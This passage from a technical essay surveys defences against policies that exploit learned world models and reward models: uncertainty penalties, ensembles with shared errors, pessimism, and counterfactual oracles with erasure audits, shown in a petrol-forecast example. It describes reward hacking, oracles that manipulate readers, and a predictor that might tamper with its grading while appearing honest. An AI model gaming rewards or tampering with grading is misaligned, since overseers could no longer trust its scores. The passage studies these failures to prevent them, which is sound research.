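The penalties and cut-offs help only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they tested each model on recordings of policies it had not been trained on. Then they trained policies inside the models without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They replayed each simulated state and action in the true simulator and compared the next states. The table shows rank correlations between estimated uncertainty and actual error, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

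| Uncertainty estimate | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Overall ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three estimates became noticeably worse for the half-cheetah, but not for the hopper, on the policies that exploited the model, which are the ones a penalty is meant to discourage. The ordinary correlation between MOReL's measure and the actual error was 0.52 to 0.55 for these policies, so the measure explained less than a third of the variation in the error.

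The estimates were better at detecting large errors than at measuring their size. When one step from the worst 1% of errors was compared with one from the rest, MOReL's measure was higher for the step with the larger error 93% of the time. But because such large errors are rare, only about 26% of the steps flagged by the measure were in the worst 1%, averaged over possible thresholds.

High disagreement between the networks indicated actual error better than it indicated distance from the recorded data. The agent can therefore go far from that data wherever the model still predicts well. Adding more networks did not consistently improve the estimates in these tests.

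### Failures with an error-free model

Sims and colleagues tested whether model errors were the whole problem by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and keeping everything else the same. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero and all the penalty methods reduce to the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a strong penalty method, with RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

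| Dataset (partly trained policy) | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The cause is the combination of short rollouts and a learned value function. Suppose rollouts last five steps, and some state is at least five steps away from every recorded state. The agent can reach it only at the end of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call such a state an edge-of-reach state. Training uses the state's estimated value to update the step before it, but never corrects that estimate, because no rollout continues from there. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the values of other states.

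They give two further pieces of evidence. First, with learned models and no penalty, the estimated values grew so large that justifying them would have required simulated rewards of around 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. Second, in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states was enough to prevent the failure, even though these made up only 0.4% of the states sampled in training.

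RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Their estimates tend to differ for states whose values training never corrects, so the minimum is pessimistic mainly there.

Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties succeed on D4RL largely by accident. Models are usually less certain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty also keeps the policy away from those states. The experiment shows that these methods can collapse without any model error. It doesn't measure how much model errors and edge-of-reach states each contribute to failures with a learned model. The D4RL models are very accurate, and Sims and colleagues say that model errors may matter more elsewhere.

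D4RL scores therefore do not directly measure protection against model exploitation. But the finding does not account for the exploitation seen elsewhere. The evolutionary algorithm in the Doom experiment scored controllers on complete simulated rounds and had no value function, so value errors could not have caused the exploitation. The finding also does not explain why robot policies did much better on real hardware after researchers corrected how their world model simulated the consequences of actions.

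### Offline learning without pessimism

Ni and colleagues question whether an offline agent should be pessimistic at all. They illustrate this with two slot machines and 100 plays. The recorded data show that one machine pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. A strong enough penalty makes the agent play the known machine every time, for an average of 50 wins. An agent that instead tries the unknown machine five times and then settles on the better one averages 48.5 wins if the unknown machine pays out 20% of the time, and 80 wins if it pays out 80% of the time.

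Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to larger tasks. It fits 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the world. Each rollout is generated by a single network, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to identify which world it is in and adapt. Training maximizes the average return over all the networks, with no uncertainty penalty.

NEUBAY also simulates much further ahead, often for hundreds of steps, which reduces its dependence on the value function. With a discount of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 8% after 256.

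On the 12 main D4RL datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. It set a new best average score on seven of 33 datasets from two benchmarks, although only three of these improvements were statistically significant. It did relatively well when the recorded behaviour was poor or fairly varied, but was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. On a group of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best method that uses a world model.

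Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average score on the 12 datasets, while a large one lowered it to 57.4. The effect differed a lot between datasets, and on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

NEUBAY drops the penalty but still guards against model error by using disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. By default, it stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. When that limit was lowered so that 10% of the recorded steps would exceed it, the average score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because rollouts became short and the value estimates far too high. The method also depends on feedback after deployment, since the agent has to see what the unknown machine pays before it can revise its estimate.

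### Current methods

Penalties and cut-offs remain standard, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both as the usual response to model error in offline learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a widely used policy-training algorithm for use on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a newer kind of world model but still ends simulated episodes when they enter unreliable regions, much as MOReL does.

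Other methods stop the rollout when the model is too uncertain, without penalizing the policy for reaching that state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modified MBPO by replacing its fixed rollout length with one that depends on the model's uncertainty. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a further development, Infoprop, which addresses a problem with choosing a random network at each step: this adds the networks' disagreement to the simulated randomness, so simulated states spread out more than real ones.

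Infoprop instead treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same true distribution and combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones. It also keeps a running total of the information lost through disagreement between the networks. A rollout ends when a single step is too uncertain or when the total passes a limit.

The racing robot that learned from 11 minutes of driving used this method. Frauenknecht and colleagues also report a system that learns a safety filter inside the trusted part of the model and uses it to block dangerous actions during real exploration. The system had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though it offers no strict guarantee.

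These methods assume that the networks are flexible enough to represent the environment, and that their errors within the trusted region are not biased in the same direction. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If all five models in the opening example had predicted between 7.8 and 8.2 for the unfamiliar action, with the same spread as for the familiar one, both actions would receive the same penalty. The agent would choose the unfamiliar action at every penalty weight and still earn 3.

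## Do these defences work on counterfactual losses?

Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and pessimism protect against errors where the candidate models disagree. With a counterfactual loss, the most damaging errors are about which causal path an effect takes, and models fitted to the same data can all get the path wrong in the same way. Pessimism can still help if the designer uses causal knowledge to choose the range of plausible models, but the predictor's answers may become vague.

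### Models that agree on the wrong path

Suppose the petrol agency fits five causal models to its records of announcements and shortages. With enough records, all five learn that announcing p raises the probability of a shortage by 0.3p. The records don't show how much of this effect comes from drivers and how much from fuel companies, so each model's split depends on its design and starting parameters. If all five share a design that attributes the whole effect to the fuel companies by default, they all estimate s = 0.3.

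The five models then make the same predictions for every possible announcement. An uncertainty penalty adds nothing to the loss, a cut-off based on disagreement never applies, and using the worst-case model gives the same loss as using any other. The agency still announces 100%, and the exploitation gap is still 0.300.

A different rule for combining the models wouldn't help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

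r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible values of the reward r. A very large β gives the mean and a very small β gives the lowest value. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If every model gives the same r, the formula returns r whatever the value of β.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for panels of AI judges. Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three judges overrate it by 5. The scores, and therefore the disagreement between judges, are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the judges' errors can distinguish them. Similarly, in the petrol example, raising s by 0.1 and lowering the drivers' effect by 0.1 changes no prediction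 about the agency's records.

Collecting more of the same data can make the problem harder to notice. As Frauenknecht and colleagues note, an ensemble's disagreement vanishes as the amount of data grows without limit, but the uncertainty about s remains.

### When experiments cannot settle the split

In the example, the agency can learn about s by recording deliveries, because its announcement reaches drivers and fuel companies separately. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that identifies cases where even experiments are not enough. These cases arise when the output influences a variable that then affects the outcome along both a permitted and a forbidden path.

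For example, drivers and fuel companies might hear the forecast in the same radio bulletin. To score an announcement, the agency must work out what would happen if the companies responded to the bulletin that follows the announcement, while the drivers responded to the bulletin that would have gone out without it. The answer depends on how the two bulletins are related in the same town on the same day, but only one is broadcast.

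In Farquhar and colleagues' general setting, this problem appears once effects last more than one time step, because the state of the world after the first step influences both delicate and robust variables later. They add that stronger assumptions can make the effect identifiable. A simulator can satisfy these assumptions by construction even if they are false of the world it simulates.

### Shared errors in reward models

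Researchers have tested ensembles extensively on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Training the language model to maximise this score often produces answers that the reward model overrates, much as a policy exploits errors in a world model.

Early results were encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judgement, to label the training data for five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the data to imitate disagreement between people.

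They then picked the best-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. The ensembles chose answers that were about 30% better than a single reward model's with correct labels, and about 75% better with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, in which further search lowers real quality. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented this. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to prevent overoptimization. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

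Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. In one summarization test, a larger reward model scored the answers selected using a single reward model higher than those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

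But even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human-rated data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way when the answers were far from their training data.

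The two experiments are compatible. In the first, a neural network defined the correct answer and much of the error came from random labels. In the second, the reward models had to learn from real human judgements and could all pick up the same misleading pattern. An ensemble of causal models fitted to the agency's records is closer to the second case, because all the models lack the same information about s.

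### What 2025 and 2026 added

A larger ensemble doesn't remove errors that its members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the quality of a language model trained on its mean score approaches a limit, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. The limit is the quality reached by training on the true reward if the members' errors cancel out on average, or on the biased reward if they share a bias.

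The benefit of adding members can run out quickly. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

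If the same correlation held for numerical scores, the mean score of nine judges would overrate the output they scored highest, out of 100 equally good ones, by about 1.7σ. The error would be 2.5σ with a single judge and 0.8σ with nine independent judges.

Using models from different developers helps less than we might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 language models from five families, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depends on both how often each model is wrong and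 how closely their errors match.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without using correct answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72, they must share an error. If both accept only the second claim, they are still wrong but consistent, so this check misses the error. A causal model with s = 0.3 is also consistent, because its equations describe a possible town that produces exactly the recorded data.

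A detector trained on labelled examples could find some of these hidden errors. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only about 65% on new ones (chance is 50%). To train a similar detector, the agency would need labels showing how an announcement's effect actually divides between the paths.

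Ensembles still have measurable benefits. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on mathematics problems, choosing the best of 32 candidate solutions to each. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not select reliably better solutions than using the mean. The model that wrote the solutions solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed small differences.

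*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic by training it to give low scores to the current language model's answers, while the language model is trained to earn high scores. This resembles RAMBO's game between a policy and a world model. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that caution during offline training, in the form of keeping a model closer to its starting behaviour, can increase reward hacking when the model later trains online.

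Long simulations have a further problem, which Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) described in *Biased Dreams*. They studied world models that, like the Dreamer systems, predict compressed representations of camera images. When a simulation started in an unfamiliar situation, it tended to drift back towards familiar ones, even if the real environment would not have. The ensemble's disagreement then shrank while the simulation moved further from reality. If the familiar situations were also rewarding, the model overestimated the return.

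Berger and colleagues observed this on four simulated robot tasks and describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. If a causal model simulated several weeks of public reaction in a similar way, it might drift towards the reactions it had learned best, and its predictions of them might look increasingly certain.

### Pessimism about logged decisions

The closest tested practice to a pessimistic counterfactual loss is learning from logged decisions, such as a website's records of which articles it showed and which ones people clicked. The designer wants to know how a different policy would have performed, but the log shows only the result of the choice actually made. Swaminathan and Joachims introduced a pessimistic method for this in 2015, called counterfactual risk minimization. It has three steps:

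1. Reweight each logged result by how much more or less often the new policy would make that choice.
2. Average the reweighted losses to estimate the new policy's loss.
3. Add a penalty proportional to the standard error of that estimate, and choose the policy with the lowest total.

Suppose a site chose at random between two articles on 10,000 visits, showing article A 99% of the time and article B 1% of the time. Readers clicked A 990 times out of 9,900 and B 15 times out of 100. The estimated click rates are 10% and 15%, but the standard errors are about 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. If the site subtracts a penalty of two standard errors, A scores 9.4% and B scores 7.3%, so the site keeps showing A.

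Jeunen and Goethals (2021) applied a similar idea in *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation*. They ranked items by a cautious lower estimate of the click rate instead of the average estimate. In simulations this improved recommendations, especially when the log was small, contained little randomness or covered many items.

These methods are for cases with too few records of a choice. The site could settle its doubt about B by showing it more often. But the petrol agency has no records of fuel companies hearing a forecast that drivers didn't hear, so reweighting its log cannot produce an estimate for that situation.

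### Uncertainty that more data doesn't remove

A hidden cause of past decisions creates a similar problem. Suppose half of a hospital's patients received drug A and 80% of them recovered, while the other half received drug B and 40% recovered. If the doctors chose the drugs at random, A is better. But the doctors may have given A to mild cases and B to severe ones without recording the severity. Mild cases might recover 80% of the time with A and always with B, while severe cases never recover with A and recover 40% of the time with B. The records would be the same, but 40% of patients would recover if everyone received A, and 70% if everyone received B.

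*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) calls disagreement between such compatible worlds delphic uncertainty. It divides uncertainty about an action's value into three parts: randomness in the environment, uncertainty from limited data within each world, and delphic uncertainty. Unlimited data would remove the second part but not the third.

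To estimate it, they train several models that each include a hidden cause and fit the records, but differ in architecture and in their initial assumptions about that cause. They then lower each action's estimated value by a multiple of the variance between the models' values for it. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, which repeats one way of explaining the data, this method deliberately looks for different explanations.

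In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the researchers hid whether patients had diabetes. Their measure of delphic uncertainty didn't fall with more data, and it rose when diabetes had more influence on the recorded treatment decisions. It was highest for the one treatment whose effects depended on diabetes.

They also used records of over 33,000 intensive-care stays and removed up to 14 variables to create hidden causes. With all 14 removed, their method's policy had an estimated score of 62.2, against 59.3 for a standard pessimistic method and 59.6 for imitating the doctors. With none removed, the scores were 67.6, 68.2 and 65.4 respectively. The extra pessimism therefore helped when hidden causes were strong and made little difference when the researchers added none. However, the method tries only some of the worlds that fit the data, so it may miss the true one.

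The petrol agency can construct compatible worlds more simply. It can fix s at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in four models, and let each adjust the drivers' effect to fit the records. The average s is then 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.112. The models' losses for an announcement p have a standard deviation of 0.112 × |p(1 − 2p)|. For announcements above 50%, adding λ times this amount to the average loss has the same effect as replacing s with

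0.15 − 0.112λ.

Without a penalty, the agency announces 75%. It announces 63% with λ = 1, the intended 60% with λ = 1.34, and 56% with λ = 2. The penalty now moves the announcement in the right direction, but the best weight depends on the true value of s and on which worlds the agency decided to include.

### The pessimistic petrol forecast

Strict pessimism requires no penalty weight. For each possible announcement, the agency computes the loss under the worst value of s between 0 and 0.3, then publishes the announcement whose worst loss is lowest. If b is the probability of a shortage when nobody reacts, the loss is

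L(p, s) = p² + (b + sp)(1 − 2p),

and it changes with s at the rate p(1 − 2p). Above 50%, this rate is negative, so the worst case is s = 0. Below 50% it is positive, so the worst case is s = 0.3. At exactly 50%, s has no effect, and the loss is 0.25 whatever happens. The worst-case loss is therefore

- (p − b)² + b(1 − b) for announcements of at least 50%
- 0.4p² + (0.3 − 2b)p + b for announcements of at most 50%

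With b = 0.6, the upper formula is lowest at p = 0.6, where the loss is 0.24. The lower formula falls steadily as p rises, but only to 0.25 at p = 0.5. The agency therefore announces 60%, as the designers intended.

With b = 0.4, the intended announcement is 40%. The upper formula becomes (p − 0.4)² + 0.24, which increases throughout its range, so its minimum is at p = 0.5. The lower formula becomes 0.4p² − 0.5p + 0.4, which decreases up to p = 0.5 because its turning point, p = 0.625, is outside its range. Both formulas give 0.25 at p = 0.5, while announcing 40% has a worst-case loss of 0.264, so the pessimistic agency announces 50%.

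The table compares this with trusting a model that misroutes the whole effect. The last two columns show how much each announcement's true counterfactual loss exceeds the lowest possible loss when s is actually 0.

| Probability without a reaction | Announcement, trusting s = 0.3 | Pessimistic announcement | Excess loss, trusting s = 0.3 | Excess loss, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0 |
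| 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Pessimism prevents the large error in the first row and reduces the one in the second. It has no effect in the third row, because the worst case for a low forecast is the model that misroutes everything. The agency then chooses the same forecast it would choose if it were scored on real outcomes. It announces less than 20% because a lower forecast makes a shortage even less likely.

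If the true s lies within the range, the worst-case loss is never lower than the true counterfactual loss, so the exploitation gap can't be positive. However, the forecast can still be wrong and can still benefit from steering.

### Choosing the set of plausible models

That guarantee fails if the range comes from an ensemble that shares a bias. Suppose b is 0.6 and s is really 0, but five fitted models all put s between 0.25 and 0.30. Pessimism over those models uses s = 0.25 for high announcements, so the agency announces 95%. The computed worst-case loss is 0.149 and the true counterfactual loss is 0.363, a gap of 0.214. The range from 0 to 0.3 comes instead from the causal assumption that the fuel companies' effect is between none and all of the total.

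A wider range makes this assumption safer but the forecast less informative. Suppose the designer cuts every path and knows only that the probability of a shortage without an announcement lies in some range. The same calculation then gives the value in that range closest to 50%. A range of 60–80% gives a forecast of 60%, and a range of 30–70% gives 50%. In the earlier example of 100 towns, experiments left open whether none or all of them would run out of petrol, so the pessimistic forecast there is also 50%.

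A reader can't tell whether such a 50% forecast means the risk is 50% or the agency doesn't know the risk. The agency could publish the range instead, or publish no forecast whenever the worst-case loss is no better than 0.25, the loss that a 50% forecast always gets.

Evidence about the paths themselves can make the forecast more precise. If delivery records show that s is at most 0.05, the pessimistic announcement for b = 0.4 falls from 50% to about 42%.

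## Can real outcomes check the model or replace it?

Pessimism makes the forecast more cautious where evidence is missing. The designer can also collect some of that evidence by hiding a few forecasts at random and recording the outcomes. The designer can then use these outcomes to train the predictor without a causal model, or to measure the error in a model-computed loss.

### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

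Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed this arrangement for a powerful AI that only answers questions but might manipulate people through its answers. Each question is a separate episode:

1. The oracle gives an answer o about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. A random device decides, with a small probability, whether to erase the answer.
3. If it doesn't, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the answer.
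4. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)².

Only erased answers can earn a reward, so the best answer is the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. An erased answer can't influence F, so the oracle gains nothing by trying to steer it. The operators can compute the score without a causal model because erasing the answer actually creates the situation in which nobody reads it.

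Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. A published forecast changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network, trained only on erased episodes, learned to predict the original profits almost perfectly, but its forecasts were wrong once they were published. If it predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the company earned 7.8.

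The operators also have to do whatever makes the answer checkable. *Contest*, a 2019 forum thread in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of choosing which research team to fund. The operators commit to funding two random teams for a year if the answer is erased, and then comparing their work. They can't put an erased question to a second oracle, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The agency would have the same problem if a newspaper published its own petrol forecast in an erased week.

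### Withholding risk scores from patients

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a close analogue in medicine. A score estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If researchers refit the score to the resulting records, it will underestimate the danger for these women.

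One solution is to leave a random group of patients unscored, treat them according to ordinary best practice, and fit the next score to their outcomes. Data from patients who were scored but not treated would not be enough, because the score influenced who went untreated.

Patients in the holdout group lose the benefit of the score, but a group that is too small makes the next score inaccurate for everyone else. Under assumptions about how quickly risks change and how accuracy improves with data, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm can be kept from growing faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger would have about 100 times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person. They argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be less ethical, because it exposes the whole population to harm from inaccurate scores.

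### Objections to erasure

In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion of the design, one commenter objects that learning will be very slow if only a small share of episodes provides feedback. The zero rewards in the other episodes might also teach the oracle the wrong thing. Another commenter suggests skipping the update in those episodes and training the oracle on other data before deployment. This earlier training would also reduce the risk that people read nearly all the answers of an oracle that has barely begun to learn.

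Rare and dangerous events are harder to deal with. Suppose a model's estimate of the daily flood risk is 2 in 1,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The difference equals two standard errors after about 4,000 erased forecasts, which takes 400,000 forecasts in total if 1% are erased. About four floods would arrive without a warning during that time.

A predictor might also behave well when its answer is erased and badly when people read it. Paul Christiano's argument in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* largely resolves this concern for ordinary learning systems. If the random choice of whether to erase the answer comes after the prediction and the predictor can't anticipate it, the erased cases are a fair sample of all cases. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, interprets Armstrong's design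 in the same way.

A fair sample can still miss rare failures. If 1% of episodes are erased, people will on average see a given kind of bad answer 99 times before it first occurs in an erased episode. The guarantee also covers only the predictor's behaviour, not people's reactions to a published forecast.

Dai lists other problems that erasure leaves open. One is that training might produce a system that tries to lower the recorded loss by any means, including tampering with the grading. Such a system would look the same as an honest predictor until it had a chance to tamper. Dai first thought a simple, secure grading program ruled this out, but later withdrew the claim.

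Some proposals go back to using a model so that operators don't have to erase answers in deployment. Their scores are therefore only as good as the model. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the world model that the system plans with. A commenter in the forum discussion suggests gathering data with random predictions, some read and some not, and then training on the prediction's direct effect with the state of the world held at its default. This is close to a path-specific objective.

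### Auditing a model-computed loss

A designer can also keep the causal model for training and use erasure only to check it. Spieler and Behnke tested Dream-MPC by comparing the returns it predicted with the returns it actually got. Erased forecasts allow a similar comparison for a counterfactual loss.

Suppose the petrol agency hides a random 1% of its forecasts. The loss of an erased forecast p is (1 − p)² if the stations run dry, which has a probability of 0.6, and p² if they don't. On average this equals the true counterfactual loss, because in this example the fuel companies would not have reacted to the forecast anyway. The two possible losses differ by 2p − 1, so the loss in a single episode has a standard deviation of

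(2p − 1) × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49(2p − 1).

The standard error of the average over n episodes is this figure divided by √n. The exploitation gap is sp(2p − 1), where s is the misrouted effect. Setting the gap equal to two standard errors gives

n = 4 × 0.24 / (sp)² = 0.96 / (sp)².

| Misrouted effect s | Announced p | Exploitation gap | Erasure episodes needed | Predictions at a 1% erasure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
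| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.026 | about 200 | about 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.111 | 35 | 3,500 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 11 | 1,100 |

The worst errors are therefore the quickest to find. These figures are minimums, because a gap of exactly two standard errors would cross that threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many episodes. If the agency makes weekly forecasts for 100 towns, it reaches 1,100 predictions in 11 weeks and 20,000 in almost four years. Shortages that affect many towns at once would slow the audit, because the episodes would not be independent.

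The factor 2p − 1 cancels out of the formula, so the agency could equally well compare the shortage rate in erased weeks (60%) with the probability its model used for scoring (0.6 + sp). Outcomes after published forecasts can't replace this test, because the model with the most misrouting scores best on them.

The audit is most useful when the designer has cut every path. Joint training could raise the model's probability of a shortage in an unannounced week from 60% to 68%, and about 150 erasure episodes would reveal that error. But if the agency uses the same episodes to choose among many models, it will tend to pick one whose measured gap is small by luck.

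Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests asking the oracle for two predictions, one that assumes erasure and one that doesn't. The difference between them shows how much manipulation is possible. In the petrol example, the predictions would be 60% and 86%. The agency could check the first against weeks when the prediction was erased and the second against weeks when it published the 86% figure.

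### Why erasure can't test a permitted path

Erasure hides the forecast from everyone, so it cuts the permitted paths as well as the forbidden ones. This made no difference in the audit above only because the fuel companies ignore forecasts.

Suppose instead that the companies react, which adds 0.1p to the probability of a shortage, and that the model represents this effect exactly. The agency correctly announces 69%, and the model-computed loss of 0.222 equals the true counterfactual loss. But the companies hear nothing in erased weeks, so the average loss in those weeks is 0.248, and the audit shows a gap of 0.026 when the true gap is zero.

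The audit can also miss an error. If the model leaves out the companies' reaction, the agency announces 60%. The model-computed loss and the erased loss are then both 0.240, so the audit detects no error, although the forecast should have been 69%.

Armstrong's post extends the counterfactual oracle to cases where the designer wants to block only some routes of influence. The score then works much like a path-specific objective. Real data can inform the score, but the score is still calculated rather than observed.

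### Showing the forecast to one group only

To test the permitted path, the agency needs weeks in which the fuel companies hear the forecast and the drivers don't. It could create them by sending the forecast privately to the companies in randomly selected towns. These weeks would be real instances of the situation that the path-specific loss describes.

*Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2024) calls this kind of experiment counterfactual randomization. Its example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage and may be biased against certain car colours. Colour could also be related to how fast people drive. The auditors edit the video so that a blue car appears red, and the AI then responds to a red car travelling at the blue car's speed. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists this as an experimental capability beyond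 passive observation and ordinary randomization.

This avoids part of the identification limit described earlier. In the example of 100 towns, giving the forecast to everyone except the drivers would show how many towns run out of petrol, because the drivers would behave as they do without a forecast.

The method requires separate channels to drivers and fuel companies. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that each causal process can act on a case only once, so the method can't help if both groups hear the same radio bulletin. The drivers also must not find out what the companies were told.

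If private messages are impractical, the agency can publish the forecast everywhere and limit petrol purchases in a random half of the towns. Where the limits prevent panic buying, any remaining effect of the forecast must come through another path. This design is enough when the effects add up, as in the petrol example, but not in the example of 100 towns. Delivery records help in both cases.

### Repairing a model with new data

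Reinforcement learning researchers usually repair an exploited world model by running the policy in the real environment, adding the outcomes to the training data, and refitting the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites DAgger, a 2011 algorithm that collects an expert's corrections where a learned system fails, as an example of this approach. The robot results described earlier also support it, since fresh data from a partly trained policy improved performance more than the same amount of old data.

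A large training dataset alone may not prevent a planner from exploiting a model's errors. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that planned with a video model trained on experience with hundreds of objects. The planner could still exploit the model's errors, which made the robots' performance inconsistent.

New data can correct the petrol agency's value of s only if they concern the separate paths, as the results of private messages to the fuel companies do. The agency learns most from high forecasts, which are also the ones a misrouting model biases it towards. After 100 weeks of privately sending the companies a forecast of 100%, the standard error of s would be about 0.05. A remaining error of that size would raise the announcement from 60% to 64%.

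### RENEW's repair from preferences

Real data can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting the world model with human preferences. People who can't demonstrate a task can still easily see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall. An annotator compares two simulated movements and picks the more realistic one. Asking which movement is better at the task could reinforce the exploitation, because the annotator might prefer a shortcut through the wall.

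If the model assigns probabilities a and b to the two movements, it predicts that the annotator will choose the first with probability a/(a + b). For example, probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 give a prediction of 80%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotator's actual choices more likely, so if the annotator picks the second movement, its probability rises relative to the first.

Comparing random movements wastes most of the labels on things the model already gets right. RENEW instead repeats the following steps:

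1. Measure how much an ensemble of models disagrees in each state.
2. Simulate movements, starting more often from states with high disagreement.
3. Collect preferences between pairs of these movements.
4. Retrain the models on the preferences and measure the disagreement again.

In the main repair test, the researchers trained models of mazes on 500 recorded moves per ensemble member and then gave them 1,600 preference labels. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly.

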